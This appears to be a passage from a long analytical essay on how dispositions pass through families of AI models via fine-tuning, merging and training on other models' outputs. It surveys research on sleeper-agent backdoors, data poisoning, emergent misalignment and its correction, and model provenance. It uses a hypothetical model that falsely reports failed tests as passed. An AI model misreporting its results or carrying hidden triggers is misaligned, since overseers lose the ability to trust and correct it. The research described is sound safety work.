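Most of these experiments concern favourite animals, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill, counting letters in words, and its results give a rough estimate of *a*. Researchers trained a Qwen model, the teacher, to 97.6% accuracy and had it answer 11,000 general instructions. They then trained a student, a fresh copy of the original model, on those answers. The student's accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points from about 27%, which closed roughly a quarter of the gap with the teacher, so *a* was about 0.24. A control student trained on the original model's answers did not improve. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, did not improve either, scoring 9.8% before training and 9.5% after.

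This kind of inheritance can also be inaccurate. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that similar traits transfer in clusters, and that a student can gain more of a neighbouring trait than of its teacher's trait. Testing only for the teacher's trait would then underestimate what the student acquired.

In the invented family, Birch and Cedar both descend from Ash. If the hospital group trained Birch on text written by Cedar, Birch might begin to report success falsely, even if the text never mentioned tests. The risk would probably be much smaller if a developer trained an unrelated model on the same text. Shared ancestry can therefore spread dispositions within a family in two ways, through copied weights and through training on text that other members wrote.

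### What later training leaves

Research on retention began with behaviours that experimenters had planted. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained finished models to become "sleeper agents", which have a harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. They found that the behaviour could survive standard safety training, and did so more often in larger models. Souly and colleagues planted a behaviour during the original training instead. They did not test whether it would survive realistic safety training, and they describe earlier findings on that question as inconclusive.

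The researchers did continue training some models on harmless text alone, and a planted habit of switching from English to German weakened slowly. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had spread the examples through the earlier training, even though the habit had been almost perfectly reliable in every version. So two models can have the same a but a different r, and testing them at the end of the earlier training will not reveal the difference.

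In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on dispositions without a trigger. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of words). For some models, about 1% of the text consisted of invented articles, stories and lectures in which AI systems behaved well. For others, the AI systems in these documents behaved badly. The models were then tested on thousands of situations, such as designing their own successor, and had to choose between a good and a bad action. The model trained without any invented documents chose the bad action 45% of the time on the main set of questions. The documents about good behaviour reduced this to 9%, and those about bad behaviour raised it to 51%.

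All versions then went through the same later training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time, and the model trained earlier on good examples chose it 9% of the time. The difference between them shrank from 36 percentage points to 25, which gives an r of about 0.7. This estimate is rough because the second test included an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest.

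The bad disposition did not last in the same way. The model trained on bad examples ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, so that later training can target it more easily. They also report that some other ways of adding the bad documents produced a lasting increase in bad behaviour. They ran each version only once, so chance may account for some of these differences. Still, a single r for a whole model would be misleading when a good disposition survives a stage of training that reverses a bad one.

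The later training in these experiments was harmless, but *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes what happens to good behaviour when it is harmful. The researchers fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice. One of the models had first been trained with reinforcement learning aimed at a range of beneficial traits. The table shows how far each model's scores fell on three tests outside medicine.

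| Test | Fall without beneficial-trait training | Fall with it |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with the Model Spec, a published code of conduct for models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The extra training made good behaviour more durable, and so lowered *a* for the bad disposition. Tice and colleagues tested for similar protection in their models, but good examples in the original training did not prevent emergent misalignment later. The studies used different models, data and tests, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning protects better than training on text about good behaviour.

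### Corrective training

When later training targets the disposition, r can quickly fall almost to zero. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on good health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced them to 0.5%. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), corrective training also carried over to tasks it had not included, so a developer may be able to repair a model without knowing which data caused the problem.

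*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distrust the very small numbers. The researchers trained a Qwen model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, and then on bad advice again. Forty good examples seemed to reverse the effect of the first bad training, and the second round of bad advice seemed to have no effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and so did the resistance to the second round. Training could still move the model from one state to the other and back.

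Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier reports implied. Their result also weakens any claim that a particular correction is permanent, because the apparent immunity came from a superficial property of the data. This artefact may not explain every case, since they studied mainly one model and one subject, and Wang's team found rapid recovery in a different model with different data.

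### Whether correction erases or hides

A model that passes its tests after correction may still have the disposition in situations the tests don't cover. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When told to format its answers as Python text, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often, and mostly to two of the eight questions. GPT-4o without any of this fine-tuning gave none.

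The researchers are right that standard tests miss this disposition, but how much of it remains also matters. Under the same Python instruction, their model trained on a mixture with 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 25% of the time. If the corrected model started near that level, the conversations removed about 98% of the disposition, even in the setting most likely to reveal it. "Hidden" is therefore a much better description of the disposition after the mixed training than after the later correction.

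Anthropic's study of production training, led by MacDiarmid, had a more worrying result. Dubiński and colleagues report that after further training with human feedback, the model in that study still behaved badly in some contexts but not in others. Human feedback usually comes from conversations, so it may do little to improve behaviour in settings that look nothing like a conversation.

Wang and colleagues found that correcting the model with either health advice or secure code removed the broad disposition. The narrow behaviour that had produced it, writing insecure code, partly survived in the model corrected with health advice, which was more likely to write such code than the one corrected with secure code. A few of the other misbehaviours they tracked also did not fully return to their original levels within 180 training steps.

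Preventing the disposition can also leave traces. One method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour expected, for example by saying that cheating on coding tasks is allowed. The model then has less reason to learn that it is generally dishonest. Anthropic has used this method in production. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that said the answers would be wrong. When they repeated the instruction in later tests on other subjects, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% if another model had written them.

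*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a more direct intervention, in which researchers identified a component of the model's internal activity that carries the misaligned character and blocked it throughout fine-tuning. After two passes through the bad data, the model gave misaligned answers 0.024% of the time, compared with 25.3% without the block. Blocking the component only after the model had become misaligned was less effective. Either the disposition had come to depend on other components too, or the later block was weaker, and the researchers could not tell which from this experiment. If the first explanation is right, a disposition becomes harder to remove once a model has learned it, which would favour catching it in the parent.

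### The same route in both directions

Each checkpoint inherits corrections as well as habits from the one before it, so one round of training may be enough to remove most of what an earlier round instilled. This works even when every model in a family has the habit and selection alone could not reduce it.

The effect on a single line can be large. Suppose every developer uses a faulty reward with a = 0.6, then applies a correction that leaves 2% of the habit. The line never gets more than about 1% of the way to the target. If one developer omits the correction, that developer's model goes about 60% of the way in one generation.

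The timing of a correction matters more in a family of models than in a single line. If the software firm corrects Cedar before anyone builds on it, one short training run keeps the habit out of every descendant unless later training brings it back. Once a thousand developers have copied Cedar, the same run changes only the firm's own file. Each developer then has to correct their own model or rebuild it from the repaired checkpoint, and those who test only in ordinary conversation may not know they need to.

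## Experiments on merging models

Fine-tuning changes one line of models at a time. Merging joins lines, so a model can inherit a trait that only one parent had. Merging can also remove the trait. In the invented family, Dogwood's weights are the average of Birch's and Cedar's, and only Cedar falsely reports success.

### Three ways to combine parents

Merging usually works on updates. A model's update is the difference between its weights and those of the model it came from, so Cedar's update is Cedar's weights minus Ash's. Averaging adds the mean of the parents' updates to the weights of their common ancestor, so an equal merge of Birch and Cedar contains half of Cedar's update. If only one of N parents has changed a weight, the average contains 1/N of that change.

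Other methods try to stop the parents' updates from cancelling out. The best known, TIES, first removes each parent's smallest changes. For each weight, it then compares the total of the increases with the total of the decreases, drops the changes on the smaller side and averages the rest. Suppose three parents change one weight by +0.6, −0.1 and −0.2. The plain average is +0.1, but TIES keeps +0.6. If the other two parents had each changed the weight by −0.4, TIES would have dropped the +0.6 and kept −0.4.

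Routing keeps the parent models separate and sends each question to the one trained for it. A trait keeps its full strength but appears only when the model that has it answers. If Birch handled medical questions and Cedar handled programming, people asking for code would get Cedar's false reports undiluted.

### Jenkin's objection to Darwin

In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin pointed out a problem for Darwin's theory. Many naturalists then thought offspring were a blend of their parents. If so, a individual with a rare, useful trait would nearly always mate with an ordinary one, and each cross would halve the difference. After ten crosses, less than a thousandth would remain, leaving selection almost nothing to favour. Mendel's discovery that parents pass on traits in discrete units answered the objection, because crossing does not dilute a rare gene.

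In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Giorgio Gilestro of Imperial College London argues that averaging models brings blending back. He analyses a child that learns from the average of its parents' outputs. With N parents, a given rare trait is N times more likely to be present in at least one of them, but N times weaker in the average. The two effects cancel, so the expected amount of the trait in the child does not depend on the number of parents. This proof applies only loosely to averaged weights, because a network's behaviour is not proportional to its weights.

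Jenkin's argument also fails, even under blending, if mutation keeps producing the variant. Training can likewise keep producing a trait in AI lineages. When many developers use the same faulty reward, a model with the resulting habit will often be merged with another model that has it too, so merging will dilute the habit very little.

### How much of a disposition survives

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, measured how much misalignment remains when a misaligned adapter is merged with different partners. They used adapters trained on bad medical or risky financial advice, which had made two models, Qwen and Llama, broadly misaligned. They merged these adapters either with each other or with a harmless adapter of the same size trained on an unrelated task. The table gives the share of broad misalignment that remained. For two misaligned parents, 100%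 means the merged model's rate equals the weighted average of the parents' rates.

| Weight given to the partner | Harmless partner (Qwen / Llama) | Misaligned partner (Qwen / Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% / 77% | 89% / 92% |
| 20% | 62% / 45% | 91% / 86% |
| 30% | 37% / 19% | 83% / 88% |
| 40% | 10% / 5% | 96% / 83% |
| 50% | 1% / 1% | 95% / 92% |

Merging a misaligned adapter equally with a harmless one halved the update but removed 99% of the broad misalignment, a much stronger dilution than Jenkin's halving. When both parents were misaligned, the merged model kept nearly all of the misalignment, even though the parents had learned it from different subjects.

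The narrow behaviour the adapters were trained for lasted longer than the broad misalignment. When the harmless adapter had a weight of 40%, the medical version of Qwen kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. Across four models and seven weights, the narrow behaviour survived significantly better in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly worse in none. A developer who tests a merged model only with general questions may therefore declare it safe while it still gives harmful advice in one field. Dogwood might likewise keep misreporting test results after losing any wider dishonesty it got from Cedar.

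The merging method also mattered. In a separate comparison with a harmless partner at a weight of 10%, plain averaging kept 85% of Qwen's broad misalignment and TIES kept 48%. When Zhou and Rodolà merged one harmless adapter, trained for retrieving information, at its natural size, a weight of 10% was enough to remove both the broad and the narrow behaviour. A harmful update with an equally strong effect could presumably dominate a merge in the same way, but they did not test one.

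Another experiment looked for an ability that only joint training produces. An adapter trained on two tasks could extract a secret word from another model 23.7% of the time. Adapters trained on only one of the tasks succeeded at most 9.5% of the time, and merges of those adapters at most 12.6%. So merging did not recreate what joint training had added, at least for this ability. All of these experiments merged adapters, and merging whole models might give different results.

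### Safe and unsafe parents

In a 2024 paper subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud and colleagues showed that merging specialist models into a safety-trained model can make it less safe, and they used synthetic safety data to prevent this (recounted in *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026). Later results confirm the danger but show that it depends on the weight given to the unsafe parent and on the model it is merged with.

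Ma and colleagues made 120 merges from three base models. Each merge combined a base model with the update from either a mathematics specialist or an "uncensored" version that no longer refused harmful requests. They used four merging methods and five weights, then gave each merged model 400 harmful requests. They counted a response as unsafe only if two automated judges agreed that it was.

On the two bases with strong safety training, each increase in the weight of the uncensored update made the model less safe. Unsafe responses rose from 20% to 61% for Qwen and from 17% to 54% for Llama. The mathematics update seemed to make both models slightly safer, but Ma and colleagues attribute most of this to the way the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. Mistral, the third base, gave unsafe responses 48% of the time before any merging. Either update raised this to between 51% and 65%,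 so a model with weak safety training could become less safe even when merged with a harmless update.

The four methods gave results within 3.5 percentage points of one another. This need not contradict Zhou and Rodolà, who found large differences between methods. Each of the 120 merges added only one update to a base, so TIES had no conflicts between parents to resolve.

Merging dilutes good traits as well as bad ones. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-tuned models with their base models. As the base's weight increased, scores on a test of toxic language fell to about the base's level, while hazardous knowledge hardly changed. In *BYOL* (2026), models specialized in Chichewa and Māori did worst on tests of bias and toxicity, but merging them with the general model, Gemma-3, brought their scores close to Gemma-3's. Both results fit the finding of *A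 Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) that merged models generally perform at a level between those of their parents.

Developers can use merging to spread a correction. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) reports that averaging in an alignment update made medical and financial models much safer, with little or no loss of skill. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) merged in safety-trained layers only where a fine-tuned model had departed from safe behaviour, which reduced harmful outputs across three models and two tasks. If the software firm published the update that corrected Cedar, other developers could try adding it to their own descendants of Cedar without repeating the training, though they would still have to test the result.

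### Drift when models learn from outputs

Lines of models can also lose or gain traits by chance. Gilestro starts with a learner that draws n outputs from its parent and reproduces their frequencies exactly. This is the Wright–Fisher model of genetic drift, in which variants become more or less common because each generation is a finite sample of the last. He measures diversity as the probability that two randomly chosen outputs differ, and it falls by a fraction 1/n per generation. With 200 outputs, it halves in about 138 generations. A trait present in 10% of a model's outputs will eventually take over in 10% of such lines and disappear from the others, even if neither training nor selection favours it.

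Real data can stop the decline. If each generation also learns from m verified real examples, and m is much smaller than n, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of the level in the real data. One real example per generation preserves two thirds of that level, and ten preserve 95%. The result depends on the number of real examples rather than their share of the training set. Conservation biologists have a similar rule that one migrant per generation is enough to keep a small population connected to a larger one.

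Preserving a particular rare item takes many more examples. An item that occurs once in 10,000 real examples has only a 63% chance of appearing in a batch of 10,000. Gilestro sees the same principle in the finding that about 250 documents can plant a behaviour in models of very different sizes, though his formula does not predict the number 250.

The number of real examples matters for how much diversity a line keeps, but the speed at which it loses a habit absent from the real data depends on their share of the training data. In the same model, the habit's expected frequency falls by a fraction m/(n + m) per generation, where m is the number of real examples and n is the number of inherited outputs. With ten real examples, the frequency halves in about 14 generations if there are 200 inherited outputs, and in about 1,390 if there are 20,000. A few real examples could therefore preserve most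 of a line's diversity while hardly reducing a habit it had picked up.

Trained networks do not exactly reproduce the frequencies in their training data. An image generator that learned repeatedly from its own handwritten digits went from thirty kinds of digit to one within fifteen generations, partly because it exaggerated whatever was common. Adding about 10% real digits preserved all thirty kinds. Networks that generated sequences instead gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost diversity more slowly than drift predicts.

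### Merges that beat every parent

Merging can restore a skill that one line has lost and another has kept. It can also combine skills from separate lines in one model, as sexual reproduction can combine useful mutations from different individuals in a single descendant. Geneticists call the genetic version the Fisher–Muller effect. Without sex, the lines carrying those mutations compete until one replaces the other.

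Gilestro trained three specialists in list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic from a model with 0.5 billion weights. The merged model answered 65% of all the questions correctly, compared with 59% for the best specialist. With 7 billion weights, the scores were 87% and 81%. In the smaller model, only the TIES merging method had a statistically clear overall advantage, although a plain average of the weights also beat the best specialist in four of five runs.

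Averaging lost its advantage on harder tasks. The average of three 7-billion-weight specialists scored 41%, no better than the best of them, while routing scored 50%. Gilestro's explanation is that averaging keeps only a fraction of each specialist's update. Half or a third may be enough if the base model can nearly do the task already, but a difficult skill may need the whole update. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that merging public models is "not universally reliable".

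### Six generations of merging

A single merge shows little about what happens when merged models become parents. Gilestro tested this in his experiment with three lineages and inherited adapters, which began from a model with 1.5 billion weights. In each generation, every lineage trained on 300 examples of its new skill and 150 examples of earlier ones. The six skills included answering science questions and working out what a pronoun refers to. Each lineage learned them in a different order, so partners had different skills at first but the same ones by the end.

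The experiment compared several merging rules, with three runs of each. A model taught all six skills without merging scored about 0.80, where 1 means every answer was right.

| Merging rule | Final score |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.796 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged model | 0.792 |
| Merge until the second generation, then stop | 0.793 |
| Merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
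| Merge with another lineage every generation | 0.27 |

Lineages with optional merging led early, 0.68 to 0.60, but the lineages that never merged caught up. By the sixth generation, the optional rule rejected every proposed merge. Lineages that were required to merge kept up for three generations and then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Merging a model with its ancestor did much less damage than merging it with another lineage, because the ancestor had not learned anything in a different way, but it still gave a worse result than leaving the model alone.

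Part of the damage came from conflicting conventions. One skill required the answers "yes" and "no", and another required "1" and "2" for a similar choice. But this conflict does not explain when the collapse began. When Gilestro postponed these two skills to the last two generations, obligatory merging failed from the fourth generation, before either skill was introduced. The adapters' age and number of skills both increased over time, so the experiment could not separate their effects.

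He then added selection by replacing the lowest-scoring lineage with a copy of the highest-scoring one after each generation. The average score rose faster at first, but the final scores barely changed, at 0.804 without merging and 0.793 with optional merging. Every lineage would have learned all six skills anyway, so selection and merging could only make that happen sooner. Selection might matter more if some useful skills arose in only one lineage.

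This work is a preprint by one author, and each experiment had few runs. Claude models wrote the code and the first draft under his direction. The six-generation experiment used only one base model. It measured skills, so it does not show whether a disposition would spread or disappear under the same rules.

### Conflict between parents

Gilestro separately tested the effect of conflicting training by teaching pairs of specialist models to sort lists in opposite orders when the question did not specify an order. Each parent scored between 0.23 and 0.25 on these questions, but the merged models scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 in three runs. Training parents for longer on unrelated skills did not cause a similar drop. Specialists trained for twelve passes through their data merged better than those trained for one.

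He also tried to predict the damage before merging. Across 39 pairs, the more often two parents gave different answers to the same questions, the worse their merge tended to be, with a correlation of 0.45. The correlation between the damage and the similarity of the parents' weight updates was 0.60 in an early set of pairs, but fell to 0.03 when he added parents that had trained on the same questions without conflict.

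*Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) reports that, in 2,415 pairs of image models, merging helped when the parents' updates pointed in similar directions and often did harm when they did not. But all of those models had learned the same task with different training settings. Similarity may help in choosing among versions of one specialist model without showing whether two different specialists contradict each other.

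A disposition can create this kind of conflict. If Cedar reports that failed tests have passed and another specialist has learned to report the failure, a model merged from the two might do either, or report results so erratically that developers discard it. Discarding it would slow the spread of false reporting, but a developer who never checks the reports would not notice that they were erratic.

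### When merging speeds or slows the spread

Most studies of merging measure whether skills survive, and Zhou and Rodolà say nobody had tested what happens to untrained behaviours before their own work. Their results suggest how selection for a skill could carry a disposition into a merged model. A developer might try several mixtures of Birch and Cedar and keep the one with the best programming score. If that is an equal mixture, about 1% of a broad disposition of the kind they studied would remain. If it gives Cedar a weight of 70%, between 19% and 37% would remain. A small difference in programming scores could therefore determine whether Dogwood inherits a disposition that nobody measured.

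Merging models with equal weights hinders the spread of any disposition that most models lack. Suppose every new model is an equal merge of two randomly chosen models and inherits the disposition only if both parents have it. A disposition carried by half the models would then reach a quarter of the next generation and about 6% of the one after. If training also gives the disposition to a fraction λ of the models that did not inherit it, its share settles at λ/(1 − λ), which is 11% for λ = 0.1. Without merging, the same training would eventually give it to every model.

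Dilution through merging no longer limits the spread when λ is 0.5 or more, because training then produces new carriers faster than dilution removes them. Dilution is also weaker if developers give carriers more than half the weight in a merge or choose partners that share the disposition. The calculation takes a result that Zhou and Rodolà obtained for one kind of misalignment in adapters and extends it to a whole population. A disposition with a stronger effect on the weights could survive merges that removed the misalignment they studied.

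## What has been observed in released models

Researchers chose the parent models in the experiments, but in public model collections thousands of developers make that choice themselves, and many record which model they started from. These records show how large real families are and how many generations they span. They contain less information about behaviour, so the clearest case in this section of an unintended habit returning in a later model comes from a company's account of its own products.

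### The size and shape of public families

Hugging Face runs the Hub, the largest public collection of models, where anyone can upload or download checkpoints. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the Hub passed 2 million public models in 2025. It grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million models between January and August 2026, according to theCUBE Research.

Each model on the Hub has structured metadata, where the uploader can list details such as its licence, languages and parent model. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the metadata of 1.86 million models and used the declared parents to rebuild their family trees. The Hub recognizes four kinds of descent: fine-tuning, adapters, merging, and quantization, which stores the same weights with less precision to save memory.

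One of these trees begins with a language model from IBM's Granite series and has 147 members over five generations. The IBM model has 18 children, 13 of them quantized copies and five fine-tuned models. Only two of the fine-tuned models have children.

Most lines of descent are short. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tuned child, 40,922 chains that reach a grandchild, and 10,965 that reach a great-grandchild. Each model in these trees has one parent, so about 79% of fine-tuned models are one step from the top of their tree, and about 6% are three or more steps away. A few lines run to nearly 40 generations.

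The trees are also wide, with about 120 million pairs of siblings, so the average fine-tuned model has about 1,250 siblings. A disposition that a popular base model has at release can therefore reach thousands of models in one generation. A disposition that first appears in a fine-tuned model is usually not passed on, because at least 79% of fine-tuned models have no fine-tuned children. Merges were much rarer than the other kinds of descent, so dilution through merging probably affected only a small part of the Hub.

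Downloads are even more concentrated than descent. Hugging Face found that the 200 most downloaded models, about 0.01% of the total, received 49.6% of all downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that only 7% of downloads went to models that had been through two or more rounds of derivation.

### How many models descend from Qwen

Alibaba's Qwen models are the most common starting point for derivative models. Hugging Face's March 2026 report counts more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives. A later Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, puts the figure at 151,448, about 5% of everything on the Hub. Google's models have 82,506 derivatives, and Meta's have about 58,000. The later report says developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of 2026.

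These numbers are not quite consistent. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* dates the figure of 113,000 to mid-2025. At 180 to 210 new derivatives a day, Qwen would have gained about 41,000 in the first seven months of 2026. It would therefore have started the year with about 110,000, slightly fewer than it had six months earlier. Hugging Face may have changed how it counts, or developers may have deleted many models.

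The choice of what to count matters even more. Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, and CCPIT gives that figure alongside the 151,448 on Hugging Face alone. *The ATOM Report* (2026) excludes models with five or fewer downloads and copies merely converted to run on a personal computer. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to one popular format, only 54 of which Qwen published itself. A converted copy should keep nearly all of its parent's dispositions, but it is not a new variant in the sense that a fine-tuned model is.

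The Qwen brand also covers more than one family of models. Alibaba has released more than 460 open models under the name, and Laufer and colleagues treat different sizes, such as the Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion weights, as the founders of separate families. Descendants of one founder do not inherit dispositions from the weights of another, but two founders may share a disposition if Alibaba trained them on the same data.

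### Why siblings resemble each other more than their parent

Laufer and colleagues treated metadata as a rough counterpart of DNA and asked how closely relatives resemble each other. They turned each model's metadata into a list of numbers, one for each common word or pair of words. Each number is the term's frequency in that record multiplied by a factor that is larger for terms found in fewer records, so that a rare tag counts for more than one that nearly everybody uses. If v and w are the lists for two models, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

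similarity = (v · w)/(|v| |w|)

The similarity is 1 if the two records use the same terms in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no terms in common. The researchers sampled groups of two, three and four models linked by fine-tuning and compared them with random pairs. The overall pattern was the same when they tried two other measures and when they repeated the analysis on model cards, the free-text documents that accompany about two thirds of the models.

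Related models were much more alike than random pairs, and similarity fell as more generations or links separated two models. Surprisingly, siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent.

Random mutation would make siblings less similar to each other than to their parent, the opposite of the pattern observed on the Hub. Suppose a parent has 100 tags and each child changes ten at random. Each child still shares 90 tags with its parent, but two siblings share only about 81, because they mostly changed different tags. If every child instead changes the same ten tags in the same way, each still shares 90 with its parent, but the siblings share all 100. Laufer and colleagues conclude that change on the Hub is directed, meaning that children differ from their parents in similar ways. Directed change belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation and can shift a whole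 population without selection, whereas random changes mostly cancel out in the average.

A slight tendency for siblings to change in the same way is not enough to explain the sibling result. Suppose that each child in a family changes a certain tag with probability u, always to the same new value. A child then matches its parent with probability 1 − u, and two siblings match with probability (1 − u)² + u². Siblings match each other more often than they match their parent only if u is above one half. If u is 60%, siblings match 52% of the time and a child matches its parent 40% of the time. If u is 15%, siblings match 74.5% of the time and a child matches its parent 85% of the time. The pattern must therefore come mainly from tags that most children in a family change.

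Metadata could account for some of the similarity between sibling models. Models fine-tuned from the same parent can share a tag naming that parent, which the parent itself does not have. If the comparison included these tags, they would make siblings look alike however much their weights differed.

Large families also dominate the result, because a parent with 500 children contributes 124,750 sibling pairs, while a parent with two contributes one. The pattern did not hold in one of the four-model arrangements, where a parent and child were more alike than a pair of siblings.

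### Which way licences, languages and documentation drift

Laufer and colleagues also examined the direction in which individual traits change. Among 320,065 parent–child pairs, 15% had different licences. For each pair of licences, they checked which one more often replaced the other, then searched for a single ordering that matched as many of these directions as possible. The best ordering matched 132 of 140 directions and 84% of the individual changes. An ordering fitted to random changes would match only a little more than half.

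Licences tend to drift from restrictive to permissive. Google's Gemma licence requires developers to pass its terms on to anyone who receives a derived model. When descendants of Gemma models change licence, they most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such requirement. According to the published abstract of *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, these changes often violate the original licence. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement. Some uploaders may instead choose a familiar licence without reading the old one.

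If 15% of lines changed licence in every generation and none changed back, about half would still have the original licence after four generations. Few lines last that long. The data come from one snapshot, so they give a rate per generation, not per month.

The listed task, such as translation or text generation, changed more often, in 23% of pairs, and 95% of those changes followed one ordering. Models tended to move from basic tasks such as extracting features from text, through translation and generation, towards classification. Base models often list many languages, while their fine-tuned children list one or a few, most often English. The researchers found no comparable drift towards Chinese, despite the growing number of Chinese models.

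A parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derived models have cards labeled as automatically generated. This label appears on fine-tuned models and adapters but not on merged or quantized ones, which suggests that fine-tuning software adds it. If the maker of Cedar warned on its card about false reports of success, an automatically generated card for Elm might well omit the warning.

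### What metadata can say about dispositions

A model's licence and its behaviour can change independently. For example, a developer can fine-tune a model to lie habitually and keep the same licence. The drift towards English is also ambiguous, because a fine-tuned model may have lost its other languages, or its maker may have listed only the one that mattered for the project. The rates of 15% and 23% therefore measure how often people and their software change what they write about models, and are not estimates of λ for the models' behaviour.

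The Price equation requires the number of descendants each model leaves and the models' traits. Family trees supply the number of descendants, at least where makers declare their models' parents. Learning the traits requires running the models and testing them.

Testing a few hundred related models could help show how often fine-tuned models keep a trait and when they acquire it separately. Suppose that a base model falsely reports success and that 140 of its 200 fine-tuned children do too. If none of the children acquired the habit independently, about 70% kept it through one generation of ordinary use by developers, which is a more realistic measure of retention than any laboratory experiment provides. If the base model lacks the habit but 140 of its children have it, they must have acquired it separately, perhaps because their developers used the same data or the same faulty reward. Siblings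 that resemble each other more than their parent would then be evidence about training, just as the same pattern in the metadata is evidence about record-keeping.

### Missing and false records of ancestry

Such a study would need records of which models descend from which, and those records are poor. The Hub does not require uploaders to name a parent model and does not check the ones they name. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier survey in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent. Some of these models have no parent because their makers trained them from random weights.

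Gaps in parentage records make model families look shallower than they are. If developers recorded a random 70% of all links, only about 34% of three-step chains would appear whole, and the rest would break into shorter ones. Gaps can also distort estimates of selection. A developer who builds on a model with a bad reputation has a reason not to name it. If the developer leaves it out, the model will seem to have fewer descendants than it does.

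*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes chains of models whose metadata list each parent but do not record whether a step was fine-tuning or quantization. It offers a method for predicting the missing label from the other fields. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), both publishers and users of models named undocumented base models as one of the main obstacles to tracing descent.

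Other records are false. Bin Adil and Aamir describe Llama3-V, a 2024 model that turned out to be largely a copy of another team's MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In 2025 an anonymous group argued that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how widely the weights vary in each layer of the two models and found a correlation of 0.927, whereas unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the claim, and no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

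Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA, a free tool that lets anyone check such claims. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a child's weights stay close to its parent's, while the weights of two models that started from different random values show almost no similarity. The tool reads a small sample of a model's weights, always from the same positions, and compares it with samples from 37 known base models. A compressed copy of Mistral's 7-billion-weight model had a similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

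The same samples can be used to estimate the proportions of each parent in a merge, because merging combines the sampled weights in the same proportions as the rest. For one real merge of three parents, the maker had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. An investigator could use such estimates to predict how much of a parent's disposition a merged model kept, but the tool needs a list of possible parents.

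In a test on 13 models whose publishers had documented their origins, modelDNA found the right parent for every model and made no false matches among 107 wrong pairings. Bin Adil and Aamir say this shows only that no errors occurred at this scale. Even if the 107 pairings were independent, the true rate of false matches could be nearly 3%, which would produce tens of thousands of false matches on a hub with almost 3 million models. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also defeat three of the tool's four measures by rearranging the model's weights without changing its behaviour.

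*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect when a thief passes off a fine-tuned copy as original work, or when someone falsely claims to have made the parent of a successful model. The method subtracts the child's weights from the parent's and adds the difference to the parent's starting weights, producing a third model that represents what fine-tuning changed. If the claimed descent is real, the parent's knowledge should equal the knowledge the child retains plus the knowledge in the third model, as measured by the models' responses to the same test inputs. The researchers report reliable results for language models, image generators and classifiers. But their theorem makes this equality a necessary condition for descent, so failing the test is stronger evidence against a claim than passing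 it is in favour. The method also needs the parent's starting weights, which few developers publish.

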